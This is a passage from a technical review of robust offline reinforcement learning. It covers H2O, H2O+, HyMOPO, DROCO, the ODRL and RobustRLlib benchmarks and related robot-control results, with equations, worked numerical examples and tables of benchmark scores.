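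### Costly trials, missing models and fast failures

In the door task, a wrong guess wastes a few steps, but a robot that tries a dangerous speed may not be able to try again. Suppose the delivery robot has 100 climbs ahead of it. With probability 0.9, a faster speed would increase the return by 1 on each climb, and with probability 0.1 it would destroy the robot on the first attempt and reduce the return by 500. The average gain from trying is $0.9\times100-0.1\times500=40$, so a policy that maximizes average return will try the faster speed, while a worst-case policy won't. Adaptation doesn't determine which objective is right, and if the robot is destroyed, it can't use what it learned.

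The researchers who favor adaptation accept this limit. Chen, Yu and colleagues note that large penalties and unsafe states that end an episode make trial and error riskier. Ni, Derman and colleagues suggest bringing back the penalty where safety is critical. In the September 2026 position paper *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues argue that adaptive policies can still be moderately conservative, but that too much conservatism removes actions that later experience might show to be useful.

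Adaptation also fails if none of the models resembles the true environment. *Model Generation with Provable Coverability for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) raises this objection to MAPLE, whose models differ mainly in their random initialization. The belief update can hide the problem. If two models assign probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002 to an observed skid, normalization changes their weights from 0.5 each to 0.33 and 0.67. The policy then favors the second model, although neither explains the skid. A system that also tracked the unnormalized probabilities could detect this and switch to a backup controller.

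Some failures happen too quickly for the belief to change enough. If the correct model starts with a weight of 0.01 and each step doubles its odds against the others, it needs seven steps to become the most likely explanation, which is too late if the robot falls after five. MAPLE and NEUBAY both did badly on the medium data for Hopper, where episodes end when the robot falls. Narrow data is a more likely cause than fast failure, because NEUBAY had the highest scores of all the methods compared on Hopper's medium-replay and medium-expert data.

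### Ambiguous data and changed physics

None of the experiments with APE-V, MAPLE or NEUBAY changed a robot's physics after training. They used either the original simulators or new images, mazes and slot machines that the training data left uncertain. They therefore test how well a policy handles gaps in its data, not physical changes such as a worn motor or a wet floor.

The argument for adaptation doesn't automatically extend to changed physics, because $P(M|\mathcal D)$ describes environments that could have produced the data. If the log contains only dry climbs, the posterior excludes wet ramps, as the model sets of pessimistic methods do, so an adaptive policy trained on it gets no training in recognizing them. A designer would have to add wet ramps to the training environments, much as Zhang and colleagues included weakened joints when they trained a policy to estimate a robot's faults.

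Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested their method, RefPlan, under changed dynamics in *Reflect-then-Plan*. RefPlan adds planning to a policy trained with a pessimistic method such as CQL. During deployment, a recurrent network turns recent experience into a belief about the dynamics. RefPlan then samples possible plans from the policy, simulates them in a learned model under that belief, and averages their actions, giving exponentially more weight to plans with higher predicted return. They report that RefPlan was more robust to shifted dynamics than competing methods. Its belief network and model learn only from the original dataset, so this robustness must come from generalization or from replanning at each step. RefPlan also starts from a pessimistic policy, so the result supports adding adaptation to pessimism more than it supports replacing pessimism.

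Ni, Jain and colleagues give two separate reasons for a policy to adapt: the data may be incomplete, and conditions may change after the data is collected. They report no experiments, and they describe most existing tests of adaptability as bandit problems or illustrative changes to a task. They propose testing a policy over several episodes, in both matching and changed environments, and letting it keep its memory between episodes. APE-V resets its belief at the start of each episode, so a robot using it would have to identify the same weak motor again each time.

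## H2O and DROCO, which learn from an imperfect simulator or another machine's data

Besides recordings from the machine they want to control, engineers often have a simulator or a large log from a similar machine. Suppose the delivery company has a ten-minute recording of driving on the real ramp and a simulator whose ramp has too much grip. The recording reflects the ramp's real physics but covers only a few speeds. The robot can try every speed in the simulator, but some of the outcomes are wrong.

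The target is the system where the policy will run, and the source is the other system. Their transition functions are $P_T$ and $P_S$. Because the learner has data from both, it can estimate how they differ, which was impossible for the methods that had data from only one kind of physics. A good result on the target shows that a method can compensate for an inaccurate simulator, but not that the policy will still work after a motor wears.

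### How H2O finds the simulator's errors

*When to Trust Your Simulator* (Niu, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced Dynamics-Aware Hybrid Offline-and-Online Reinforcement Learning (H2O). H2O runs the policy in the simulator throughout training and learns from the simulated and real transitions together.

Two classifiers learn to tell real data from simulated data. One receives the whole transition and outputs $p(\text{real}|s,a,s')$. The other receives only the state and action and outputs $p(\text{real}|s,a)$. By Bayes' rule, their odds give the ratio between the real and simulated physics:

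$$\frac{P_T(s'|s,a)}{P_S(s'|s,a)}=\frac{p(\text{real}|s,a,s')}{1-p(\text{real}|s,a,s')}\bigg/\frac{p(\text{real}|s,a)}{1-p(\text{real}|s,a)}.$$

Suppose that at speed 2 the robot reaches the top 90% of the time in the simulator and 60% of the time on the real ramp, and otherwise skids. With equal amounts of real and simulated data at that speed, the first classifier should output 0.4 for a successful climb and 0.8 for a skid, and the second should output 0.5. The ratios are then 0.67 for a climb and 4 for a skid. If the simulator supplied ten times as much data at that speed, both classifiers' outputs would shift toward "simulated", and the division would cancel that shift.

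H2O uses the ratio in two ways. It measures the dynamics gap at each state and action, $u(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'\sim P_S}[\log(P_S/P_T)]$, which is 0.23 in this example, and rescales the gaps into weights $\omega$ that add up to 1. It also weights the error on each simulated transition. With $\mathcal D$ for the real data, $\mathcal B$ for the simulated data and $y$ for the usual target, the Q-function minimizes

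$$\beta\Big[\log\sum_{s,a}\omega(s,a)e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}Q(s,a)\Big]+\tfrac12\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q-y)^2\big]+\tfrac12\mathbb E_{\mathcal B}\Big[\tfrac{P_T}{P_S}(Q-y)^2\Big].$$

The bracket after $\beta$ is CQL's penalty with the gap weights added. It lowers the value of a simulated action in proportion to $\omega e^Q$, so actions with large gaps and high values are lowered most, and it raises the values of actions in the real data. The weighted error at the end corrects the simulator's outcomes. If reaching the top is worth 10 and skidding is worth 0, the average next value is 9 in the simulator. After weighting, it is $0.9\times0.67\times10=6$, as on the real ramp.

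Niu and colleagues analyze a simplified version of the penalty and find that it in effect lowers the reward where an action's share of the total gap exceeds its share of the real data, and raises it where the share of the gap is smaller. H2O is therefore pessimistic about actions that the simulator seems to get wrong or that lack real data, and deliberately optimistic about the rest.

Deterministic simulators cause the same problem for H2O as for RFQI's total variation sets. If a joint is slightly stiffer in the simulator, the real and simulated next states never match, so the true ratio is 0 for every simulated transition and the true gap is infinite. H2O still gets usable estimates because its classifiers are smooth networks and it estimates the gap from random next states sampled around the simulated one. The estimates therefore depend on this smoothing as well as on the physics.

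### Altered gravity, friction and noise

For their main tests, Niu and colleagues treated the original HalfCheetah as the real robot and gave H2O a flawed copy as the simulator, with twice the gravity, 0.3 times the friction, or strong random noise on every action. The real data came from D4RL. They compared H2O with SAC trained only in the simulator, CQL trained only on the real data, and DARC, which trains in the simulator but lowers the reward for transitions that similar classifiers find unrealistic. The table gives average returns in the original environment over five seeds.

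| Real data | Simulator error | SAC | CQL | DARC | H2O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | gravity | 4,513 | 6,066 | 5,011 | 7,085 |
| | friction | 2,684 | 6,066 | 6,113 | 6,848 |
| | noise | 4,137 | 6,066 | 5,484 | 7,212 |
| Medium-replay | gravity | 4,513 | 5,774 | 5,105 | 6,813 |
| | friction | 2,684 | 5,774 | 5,503 | 5,928 |
| | noise | 4,137 | 5,774 | 5,137 | 6,747 |
| Medium-expert | gravity | 4,513 | 3,748 | 4,759 | 4,707 |
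| | friction | 2,684 | 3,748 | 9,038 | 6,745 |
| | noise | 4,137 | 3,748 | 5,288 | 5,280 |

H2O did best with medium and medium-replay data. With medium-expert data, DARC did best each time, but its lead was clear only in the friction test. CQL's return of 3,748 looks like a training failure, since it reached 6,066 with the medium data alone.

Niu and colleagues then removed parts of H2O in the test with doubled gravity and medium-replay data. The full method's return was 6,813. Giving every simulated action the same weight in the penalty lowered it only to 6,675, and removing the penalty lowered it to 6,501. Removing the correction for wrong outcomes, but keeping the penalty, lowered it to 4,721, below CQL. Removing the penalty as well raised it to 5,290. In this test, H2O succeeded mainly because it corrected the simulator's outcomes, and the penalty added much less.

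### The wheel-legged robot and H2O+

Niu and colleagues also tried H2O on a real robot that balances on two wheeled legs. The policy received the body's tilt and position and their rates of change, and set the wheel motors' torque. A person had driven the robot to record 100,000 transitions. The simulator left out the motors' dead zones, in which a small command has no effect, and modeled sliding friction poorly.

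In the first task, the robot had to stand still. With H2O it was steady after 11 seconds, but with CQL it hit the ground and was out of control within 12 seconds. It lost its balance almost at once with SAC, DARC or a version of DARC that also trained on the real data. In the second task, the robot had to move at 0.2 meters per second. It stayed close to that speed with H2O but drove at nearly twice that speed with CQL, and the other methods again failed at the start. These are traces of the robot's motion, not success rates over many attempts, but the differences are large.

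H2O did poorly in a second trial on a wheel-legged robot a year later. For *H2O+*, Niu, Ji and colleagues (2023) recorded only 16,588 transitions, about 90 seconds of driving, and tested the policies on a furry carpet. In the standing task, H2O, SAC and DARC all fell within three seconds. IQL, which used only the real data, kept its balance for over 30 seconds but swung by as much as 1.6 meters. The new method, H2O+, also stayed up and moved no more than 0.2 meters. In the forward-driving task, H2O fell within four seconds, IQL went backward and H2O+ followed the target speed. H2O may have failed because it had only a sixth as much data as in the first trial or because the carpet made the task harder.

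H2O+ drops the CQL penalty and the gap estimate, but keeps the ratio that corrects simulated outcomes. It learns a value function $V$ from the real data alone, using IQL's lopsided error, and mixes it into the target for both kinds of data. Leaving out SAC's bonus for randomness, the target is

$$y=r+\gamma\big[\lambda V(s')+(1-\lambda)Q(s',a')\big],\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot|s').$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, if $V$ gives a next state a value of 6 and $Q$ gives it 10, the combined estimate is 9.6. The real data therefore lowers the estimate only slightly, and the policy can still explore freely in the simulator.

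Niu, Ji and colleagues compared the methods on more kinds of simulator error, including thighs of the wrong size, restricted joints and a torso four times too long. The table gives average returns over nine flawed simulators for HalfCheetah and seven for Walker2d.

| Real data | SAC | CQL | IQL | DARC | H2O | H2O+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 4,594 | 6,066 | 5,605 | 6,054 | 6,896 | 7,187 |
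| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 4,594 | 5,774 | 5,207 | 5,863 | 6,573 | 6,947 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 1,865 | 3,261 | 3,390 | 1,624 | 2,738 | 3,596 |

On Walker2d, H2O did worse than either method that ignored the simulator. H2O+ did better than both, but it beat IQL by only 206 points. DARC did very well when the simulator was nearly right, scoring 9,127 with HalfCheetah's thighs too small, but it scored only 724 with the long torso.

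The correction for wrong outcomes again mattered most. Without it, H2O+ fell from 6,861 to 5,579 in the gravity test, while any $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5 gave scores between 6,563 and 6,861. The advantage of less pessimism shrank as the simulator got worse. H2O+ led H2O by 319 points at 1.25 times normal gravity, but the two were level at three times normal gravity.

### HyMOPO and the cases where one source was better

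Hybrid methods often do worse than the better of their two sources, which they should at least match. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (Linial, Tennenholtz and Shalit, 2024) introduces tests in which the simulator has the wrong physics, noisy or missing observations, or noise on the actions, and others in which the dataset itself is misleading.

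They added a hybrid method of their own, HyMOPO, which learns a correction to the simulator. For every recorded state and action it asks the simulator for the next state, and trains a network $f$ to supply the difference:

$$s'\approx s'_{\text{sim}}(s,a)+f(s,a).$$

If the simulator moves the robot 0.5 meters but the logged distance is 0.4, $f$ learns a correction of −0.1. The policy then trains on short runs in the corrected simulator, as in MOPO. Linial and colleagues set MOPO's uncertainty penalty to zero, so HyMOPO's reward does not discourage unfamiliar actions. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any recorded state.

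The next table gives normalized scores on HalfCheetah when the simulator had twice the real gravity. MOPO, TD3+BC and IQL used only the real data.

| Real data | SAC in simulator | MOPO | TD3+BC | IQL | H2O | HyMOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.1 | 36.2 | 12.2 | 14.7 | 36.7 | 36.1 |
| Medium | 35.1 | 66.1 | 48.3 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 72.9 |
| Medium-replay | 35.1 | 67.8 | 42.8 | 44.4 | 54.8 | 66.5 |
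| Medium-expert | 35.1 | 49.2 | 84.3 | 94.3 | 41.2 | 95.1 |

HyMOPO matched or nearly matched the best single source on every dataset. H2O fell far behind IQL on medium-expert data. Niu and colleagues reported a return of 4,707 for H2O on that data, which corresponds to a score of about 40, so a stronger baseline than their CQL would have beaten H2O there by a wide margin.

Adding poor real data to a decent simulator could lower scores. When the simulator's only fault was low friction, SAC scored 65.9 without any real data. With the random dataset added, HyMOPO scored 40.0 and H2O scored 30.4. When the simulator hid one relatively unimportant sensor reading, SAC scored 83.3, while HyMOPO scored 35.7 and H2O scored 25.2 with the same random data.

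Adding a poor simulator could also lower scores when the data was good. With strong noise in the simulator's observations, HyMOPO scored 56.2 and H2O 33.9 on medium-expert data, while TD3+BC scored 84.3 without the simulator. Sometimes either source alone worked better than the two combined. When the simulator hid an important reading, SAC scored 64.0 using only the simulator and MOPO scored 66.1 using only the medium data, but HyMOPO scored 52.5 and H2O 44.0 using both.

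The hybrids did worst with hidden confounding, where something missing from the log affected both the recorded actions and the outcome. Linial and colleagues give a numerical example that also fits the delivery robot. Suppose the ramp is dry on two days out of three, and the human driver uses the low gear only on wet days.

| | Dry ramp | Wet ramp | All days | In the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low gear succeeds | 50% | 25% | 42% | 25% |
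| High gear succeeds | 33% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

The low gear is better in all weather, but it looks worse in the log because it was recorded only on wet days. More data of the same kind would not help. To create this problem in HalfCheetah, Linial and colleagues added noise to the recorded states or deleted a reading that the behavior policy had used. With the stronger noise in medium-expert data and doubled gravity in the simulator, HyMOPO scored 16.8 and H2O scored 13.0. SAC trained only in that simulator scored 35.1, and TD3+BC trained only on the noisy data scored 33.5.

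These results all come from one robot and three seeds. Linial and colleagues used the settings from the original papers, arguing that nobody could tune for an error unknown in advance. H2O might do better with tuning, but a user without access to the target could not tune it.

### ODRL: no method wins everywhere

Each of these papers chose its own simulator errors, which makes their results hard to compare. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ODRL*, therefore built a common benchmark. The source is the unchanged simulator and the target is an altered one. For four running robots, ODRL includes four kinds of change:

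- friction at 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times its normal value
- gravity at the same four multiples
- kinematic shifts, which restrict how far certain joints can turn, as if they were broken
- morphology shifts, which change the size of a limb or the torso

Kinematic and morphology shifts come in easy, medium and hard versions, giving 80 running tasks. There are also 18 mazes with altered layouts and 24 tasks for a robot hand with restricted or shortened fingers. The source and target domains can each be a live simulator or a fixed dataset. A target dataset for the running robots has only 5,000 transitions, because with plenty of target data an ordinary offline method could learn without the source domain. ODRL also supplies reference returns for each altered task, so scores reflect what is possible under the new physics rather than in the original environment.

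In the main comparison, the methods could take a million steps in the source and 100,000 in the target. No method was best across all the changes. PAR, which penalizes source transitions that look unlike the target's in a learned representation, did best on the running robots but failed on the robot hand. No method, including PAR, got a meaningful score in the mazes. Plain SAC, trained on the pooled data as if it all came from one environment, did surprisingly well on many tasks.

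The policies in this comparison could practice in the target, so it didn't test offline learning. Lyu and colleagues ran smaller comparisons with fixed datasets, on two tasks for each arrangement. Pooling the data again sometimes worked better than methods designed for the problem, including H2O. When the expert data came from the source, methods with CQL-style penalties could outperform methods that imitated the recorded actions.

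A larger change did not always make learning harder. Almost every method did well, for example, on the four-legged robot with severely restricted ankles. A policy's return in the source was also a poor predictor of its return in the target. Niu and colleagues had found the same when comparing simulated returns with results on their real robot.

*Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that data from a source with different dynamics does not, in general, reduce the amount of target data a learner needs unless something is known about how the dynamics differ. This is a theoretical reason to expect mixed results.

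### A second change after training

H2O and the methods in ODRL deal with a mismatch between the source and the target. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025, for ICLR 2026) also studies what happens when the target changes after training. For example, a company might train a policy on data from a simulator and a real robot, then use it on that robot as the robot's parts wear out.

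Qiao and colleagues first tested an existing method, IGDF, which learns to recognize source transitions that resemble the target's and discards the rest. The target was a normal Hopper and the source was one with restricted joints. Both datasets came from expert policies. After training, they restricted the target robot's joints as well. The return fell by 40.9% at the medium level and 72.4% at the hard level.

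With only a tenth of the target data, the losses were larger at every level. A mild change in the robot's shape reduced the return by 66.9%, compared with 21.8% for the policy trained on all the target data. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the few target transitions. IGDF's filter may also contribute. The source data came from a robot with restricted joints, but the filter is designed to remove the transitions where the restriction makes a difference.

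### DROCO's robust operator

Their own method, Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning (DROCO), treats the two datasets differently. Let $V(s')$ be the value of the best recorded action in the next state. The robust cross-domain Bellman operator gives these training targets:

$$y=\begin{cases}r+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim P_T}[V(s')]&\text{for target data,}\\[4pt] r+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal P_\epsilon}\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}[V(s')]&\text{for source data.}\end{cases}$$

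The set $\mathcal P_\epsilon$ contains all models within a Wasserstein distance $\epsilon$ of the source's physics. Unlike RFQI's total variation set, it can include a slightly stiffer joint without including every possible model. Data from the target robot keeps its ordinary Bellman targets because this data is scarce and the policy relies on it to perform well on the unchanged robot.

Nobody can search through all the models in the set. DROCO replaces this search with one over next states:

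$$\min_{P\in\mathcal P_\epsilon}\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}[V(s')]\;\to\;\mathbb E_{s'\sim P_S}\Big[\min_{\bar s:\,d(s',\bar s)\le\epsilon}V(\bar s)\Big].$$

The target represents uncertainty about the physics as a small perturbation, up to $\epsilon$, of the recorded next state. Suppose the simulator tilts the robot to 4 degrees, where the value is 10, and $\epsilon$ is half a degree. If the lowest value between 3.5 and 4.5 degrees is 8, the target uses 8 instead of 10.

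The two sides are equal only if every outcome can move by at most $\epsilon$, although the paper presents them as equal without this condition. The Wasserstein distance limits only the average movement. For example, if the original model predicts a tilt of 4 degrees and $\epsilon$ is half a degree, the formula considers tilts only up to 4.5 degrees. If the value is 10 at all of those tilts and 0 at 6 degrees, where the robot tips over, the formula gives 10. But the set also includes a model in which the robot reaches 6 degrees a quarter of the time and otherwise stays at 4, because the average movement is half a degree. The expected value under that model is 7.5. The formula is exact when both the old and the new physics are deterministic, as in most of these simulators.

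With this limit on movements, the theory covers both kinds of mismatch. If the neighborhood around each source outcome contains every outcome possible on the target, the learned Q-values do not exceed the true ones for the best policy that stays within the recorded actions. They can be too low by at most $2\gamma\epsilon K/(1-\gamma)$, where $K$ limits how quickly the Q-function changes between states. A larger neighborhood also covers some further changes to the target, and the learned value remains a lower bound on the return. But a larger $\epsilon$ makes the policy more cautious on the unchanged robot.

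### What DROCO does in practice

The program doesn't use a fixed $\epsilon$. It trains seven models of the dynamics on the target data and has each one predict the next state for every source state and action. The training target for source data is

$$y=r+\gamma\big[V(s')-\beta u\big],\qquad u=V(s')-\min_i V(s'_i),$$

where $s'$ is the recorded outcome and $s'_i$ is the prediction of model $i$. If the recorded outcome has a value of 10 and the lowest predicted one is 7, the target uses 7 when $\beta$ is 1 and 8.5 when $\beta$ is 0.5. DROCO also limits the influence of very large errors with a Huber loss, which grows linearly instead of quadratically beyond a threshold. IQL then trains the policy.

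With $\beta=1$, the recorded next state cancels out, and the source supplies only states, actions and rewards. DROCO then resembles RRPI, which also uses the worst prediction in an ensemble, and shares its limitation. As the target data grows, the models' predictions should converge, leaving little margin for changes such as a worn motor, whereas the theory relies on a deliberately enlarged neighborhood.

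### DROCO's results

Qiao and colleagues used a tenth of each D4RL dataset as target data and about a million transitions from an altered robot as source data. With kinematic shifts in the source, DROCO averaged 69.1 over 16 tasks in the unchanged target environment. OTDF, which selects source data by its distance from the target data, averaged 60.6, and IGDF averaged 60.3. These two filtering methods improved little on IQL trained on the pooled data, which averaged 57.8. With morphology shifts, the averages were 72.9 for DROCO, 64.1 for OTDF, 63.3 for IGDF and 61.4 for IQL.

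They then changed the target robot's joints or shape, or applied a minimum-Q perturbation, which here moves the robot itself to the nearby state with the lowest Q-value. In the tests of RORL, the minimum-Q attack falsified only the observation. The table gives the share of the normal score that each method lost, for policies trained on expert data with kinematic shifts in the source.

| Robot and change | DROCO | OTDF | IGDF |
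|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, easy kinematic | 19.3% | over 50% | over 50% |
| HalfCheetah, easy morphology | 42.1% | 62.4% | 78.9% |
| HalfCheetah, minimum-Q at 0.2 | 37.9% | 73.6% | 84.0% |
| Walker2d, minimum-Q at 0.2 | 23.4% | 55.9% | 75.3% |

DROCO's losses on HalfCheetah are smaller than OTDF's even though DROCO started with a lower score. Without changes, DROCO scored 67.4 and OTDF scored 79.6. After the easy change in shape, their losses leave DROCO with about 39 points and OTDF with about 30.

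The minimum-Q test favors DROCO because its training already lowers the value of actions that might lead to a bad nearby state. The joint and shape changes are more independent tests. DROCO lost twice as much from the change in shape as from the restricted joints. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the source data, which included restricted joints but no altered shapes. Ayabe and colleagues' fine-tuned policies were also most robust to the type of fault they had trained on. OTDF and IGDF had the same source data as DROCO but still lost over half their score when the joints changed, so source data that includes a change is not enough if the method filters much of it out.

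In tests using between 10% and 100% of the D4RL datasets, more target data made all three methods more robust to minimum-Q perturbations. The convergence of DROCO's models therefore did not cancel the benefit of better data in these tests.

Qiao and colleagues chose $\beta$ separately for each dataset, and values of 1 or less usually gave the best score in the unchanged target. Fixing $\beta$ at 1 for every task generally made the policies slightly worse there but marginally more robust to changes. Tuning DROCO only on the unchanged robot would therefore tend to give too little pessimism for a robot that will wear out.

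## RobustRLlib and a common test of twelve offline methods

Developers designed their own tests for most of the methods described so far, each with different robots, data and disturbances. In September 2026, Ni, Jain and colleagues named only two notable benchmarks that test offline methods under changed conditions: ODRL and the Procgen study by Mediratta and colleagues. A month later, Chen and colleagues published RobustRLlib, a library that tests twelve offline methods under the same physical changes. The robust methods scored higher on average than the standard ones, but much of their lead came from IQL, a strong underlying learner, and little came from the robustness mechanisms.

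### Robust-Gymnasium and earlier tools

Tools for disturbing a policy existed before RobustRLlib. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) offered settings for delays, noise, and sensor or motor values that drop out or get stuck. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a larger collection with over sixty tasks, from simple games to robot arms and humanoids. A user picks a task and adds one or more "disruptors", which alter the observation, the reward, the action or the environment. A disruptor can act randomly or adversarially, at every step or occasionally.

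Gu and Shi, who also worked on RobustRLlib, distinguished disturbances present in both training and testing from those that appear only in testing. On HalfCheetah, they added random noise to the observations or actions of policies trained with PPO. Performance fell quickly as the noise grew, especially when training had not included it. An offline policy trained on clean data has also seen no noise in training, but they did not test any offline methods.

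### The methods and the changes

RobustRLlib includes four standard offline methods and eight robust ones.

| Method | How it works | Intended change |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | learns only from recorded actions | none |
| TD3+BC | adds imitation to TD3 | none |
| MOPO | penalizes uncertain model predictions | none |
| SynthER | trains IQL on extra, generated transitions | none |
| RFQI | uses worst-case training targets | dynamics |
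| RORL | smooths the policy and Q-function | observations |
| ATLA-IQL | trains IQL against an adversary that falsifies observations | observations |
| RSC-IQL | alters state variables that seem causally irrelevant, then trains IQL | appearance and task cues |
| RAMBO | trains a pessimistic model of the dynamics | dynamics |
| ROMB | trains IQL with an adversarial model, as in ROMBRL | dynamics |
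| FWM | trains IQL on generated futures of several steps | dynamics |
| PLR-PVL | chooses among the futures from three generative models | dynamics |

Each offline method learned from one dataset of about a million transitions per task. For Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, Chen and colleagues used Minari's medium data. The other tasks were opening a door with a robot hand, steering a ball through a maze and landing on the moon. They trained each method with five seeds, froze the policies and ran each for 20 episodes per condition.

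The main grid has 220 conditions, 110 for the offline methods and 110 for eight online ones. It groups them into four levels of severity. These are some of the offline settings, where plain numbers are multiples of the normal value:

| Task and change | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robots: gravity, body dimensions or motor strength | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% | ±40% |
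| Door: latch friction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Maze: motor strength | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Moon landing: wind | 5, 10 N | 15 N | 20 N | 25, 30 N |

The levels only rank the settings within a task, so level 4 is harder in some tasks than in others. Every condition in the main grid changes the physics or the executed action, and none corrupts the observations. RORL and ATLA-IQL are therefore tested only on changes they were not designed for.

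A separate set of 44 conditions tests individual disturbances on Hopper, including false observations and delays. Nine more, including the combined changes, bring the total to 273.

### The pooled lead and what it measures

Chen and colleagues first pooled all 20 methods, online and offline, and compared the average normalized score of the 14 robust methods with that of the 6 standard ones. The robust methods scored 10.3 points higher under the mildest changes and 5.1 points higher under the strongest. Both groups' scores fell as the changes grew.

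The robust group's lead shrank as the changes became more severe. If the lead came mainly from resistance to the changes, one would expect it to grow, at least until both groups failed. The robust group may already have been ahead under the original physics, or nearly every policy may fail under the strongest changes, which would bring all the scores closer together. The main grid includes tests in the original environments, so it's possible to calculate what share of its original score each method kept. That would help to distinguish these explanations, but the pooled comparison doesn't use it.

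The pooled comparison also mixes online and offline methods. Six of the 14 robust methods learn online, compared with two of the six standard ones, and three of the six online tasks differ from the offline tasks. Part of the lead could come from this mix.

### Comparing each method with its own base

A paired comparison avoids much of this problem. It takes the robust method's score and subtracts the score of the base learner it was built on, under the same conditions. For example, FWM is IQL with generated futures, so its paired gain is its score minus IQL's. Its pooled gain is its score minus the average score of all six standard methods, so it also reflects how good IQL is.

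The next table gives both. The brackets contain 95% intervals, which Chen and colleagues calculated by resampling the training seeds 10,000 times.

| Group | Paired gain | Methods paired | Pooled gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 3 | 9.5 |
| Online, changed training environment | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 2 | 9.6 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 1 | 2.9 |
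| Offline, changed data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 1 | 7.6 |
| Offline, generative models | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 3 | 9.8 |

The generative methods have the largest pooled gain in the table, 9.8 points, but they beat IQL by only 2.5. The remaining 7.3 points are IQL's lead over the average standard method. The group that changes the data has a pooled gain of 7.6 points, even though RSC-IQL, which belongs to that group, did no better than IQL.

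Only one of the three offline intervals excludes zero. Two of the three offline figures each come from a single method, 3.8 from ATLA-IQL and −0.1 from RSC-IQL. The intervals account for differences between training runs but not for the choice of methods and tasks, so neither figure supports a conclusion about a whole group. The 2.5 for the generative methods is the most useful figure because it covers three methods that were designed for changed dynamics and tested mostly on them.

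RORL, RFQI and RAMBO have no paired gain because the library contains no matched baseline for them, although suitable baselines exist. Panaganti and colleagues compared RFQI with FQI, and Rigter and colleagues ran RAMBO without its adversarial updates.

The table still gives a rough estimate for these methods if both kinds of gain use the same task weights. If IQL is 7.3 points above the standard average, RSC-IQL is about 7.2 above it. RSC-IQL and RAMBO average 7.6, so RAMBO must be about 8.0 above the standard average, less than a point better than IQL.

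By the same reasoning, ATLA-IQL is about 11.1 points above the standard average. The group it shares with RORL and RFQI is only 2.9 points above, so those two must average about 1.2 points below the standard methods. Chen and colleagues call RORL their strongest offline robust method. If that holds on the main grid, RORL scores at least as high as ATLA-IQL, and RFQI must be at least 13 points below the standard average.

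### Intended targets and actual strengths

Chen and colleagues conclude that methods do not reliably do best under the type of change they target. In tests of individual disturbances on Hopper, the best offline method varied with the type of disturbance. Among the online methods, DR-SAC did best under changed dynamics and delayed execution, and ATLA-SA-PPO did best under false observations and altered actions.

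DR-SAC here means SAC trained with randomized physics, which is unrelated to Cui and colleagues' Distributionally Robust Soft Actor-Critic. For the running robots, it sets gravity, body dimensions and motor strength to random values between 0.9 and 1.1 times normal at the start of each training episode. ATLA-SA-PPO trains a PPO policy against an adversary that falsifies the policy's observations.

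Both online methods therefore led on the change they were designed for, and each also led on another. The main grid better supports the conclusion. ATLA-IQL had the largest paired gain of the offline groups, although it targets observations, which the grid doesn't change. RFQI targets dynamics, but its estimated score was low. However, the generative methods, which also target dynamics, had the highest pooled gain, though most of it came from IQL.

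### Several changes at once

A robot in use may have worn motors, a noisy sensor and a delayed controller at the same time. Chen and colleagues tested RORL and ATLA-SA-PPO under such combinations on two tasks. For Hopper, they took the settings from work on humanoid robots:

- friction at 0.38 to 1.06 times normal
- the mass of the body parts at 0.81 to 1.17 times normal
- motor strength at 0.84 to 1.14 times normal
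- pushes of 119 newtons on the torso
- random noise in the motors
- a delay of one or two control steps, or 8 to 16 milliseconds

The other task was Pusher, in which a robot arm pushes an object to a goal.

Under the combined changes, both methods fell below half of their nominal scores on both tasks and did worse than under any single type of change. Among individual changes, altered dynamics lowered scores the most. The delay came second on Hopper, lowering the score by about two-thirds, and moving the goal by 25 centimeters came second on Pusher, lowering the score by about a quarter.

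These results show that RORL is fragile, but they give less information about the effect of combining changes. If the delay alone removes two-thirds of Hopper's score and changed dynamics remove more, either is enough to bring it below half. The ranking of the changes also depends on how Chen and colleagues grouped and scaled them. On Hopper, "dynamics" combines changes to friction, mass and motor strength with pushes, while the delay is a single change.

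The Pusher settings multiply the mass of the arm's parts by factors from 0.03 to 32 and the damping of its joints by up to 1,800. Some of these arms may be impossible for any policy to control well. Unlike ODRL, RobustRLlib scores every condition on a scale fixed in the original environment, so the results don't show how much of the loss was avoidable.

Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 study combinations of changes in more detail. They test vision-language-action policies, which control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction, rather than offline reinforcement learning policies. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), five policies succeeded in 69.6% to 99.2% of attempts under four changes applied one at a time, but in only 9.2% to 12.9% under three combinations of them.

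That drop is too large to be the sum of separate failures. The OpenVLA-OFT policy succeeded in 69.6% of attempts under one change and 94.2% under another. Even if the two changes never caused the same attempt to fail, adding their failure rates would leave a success rate of 63.8%. The actual success rate with both changes was 12.5%. However, all five policies scored close to 12.5% under the combinations, which is the score for solving one of the benchmark's eight test tasks and failing the rest. The drop may therefore depend heavily on how these particular changes affect those tasks.

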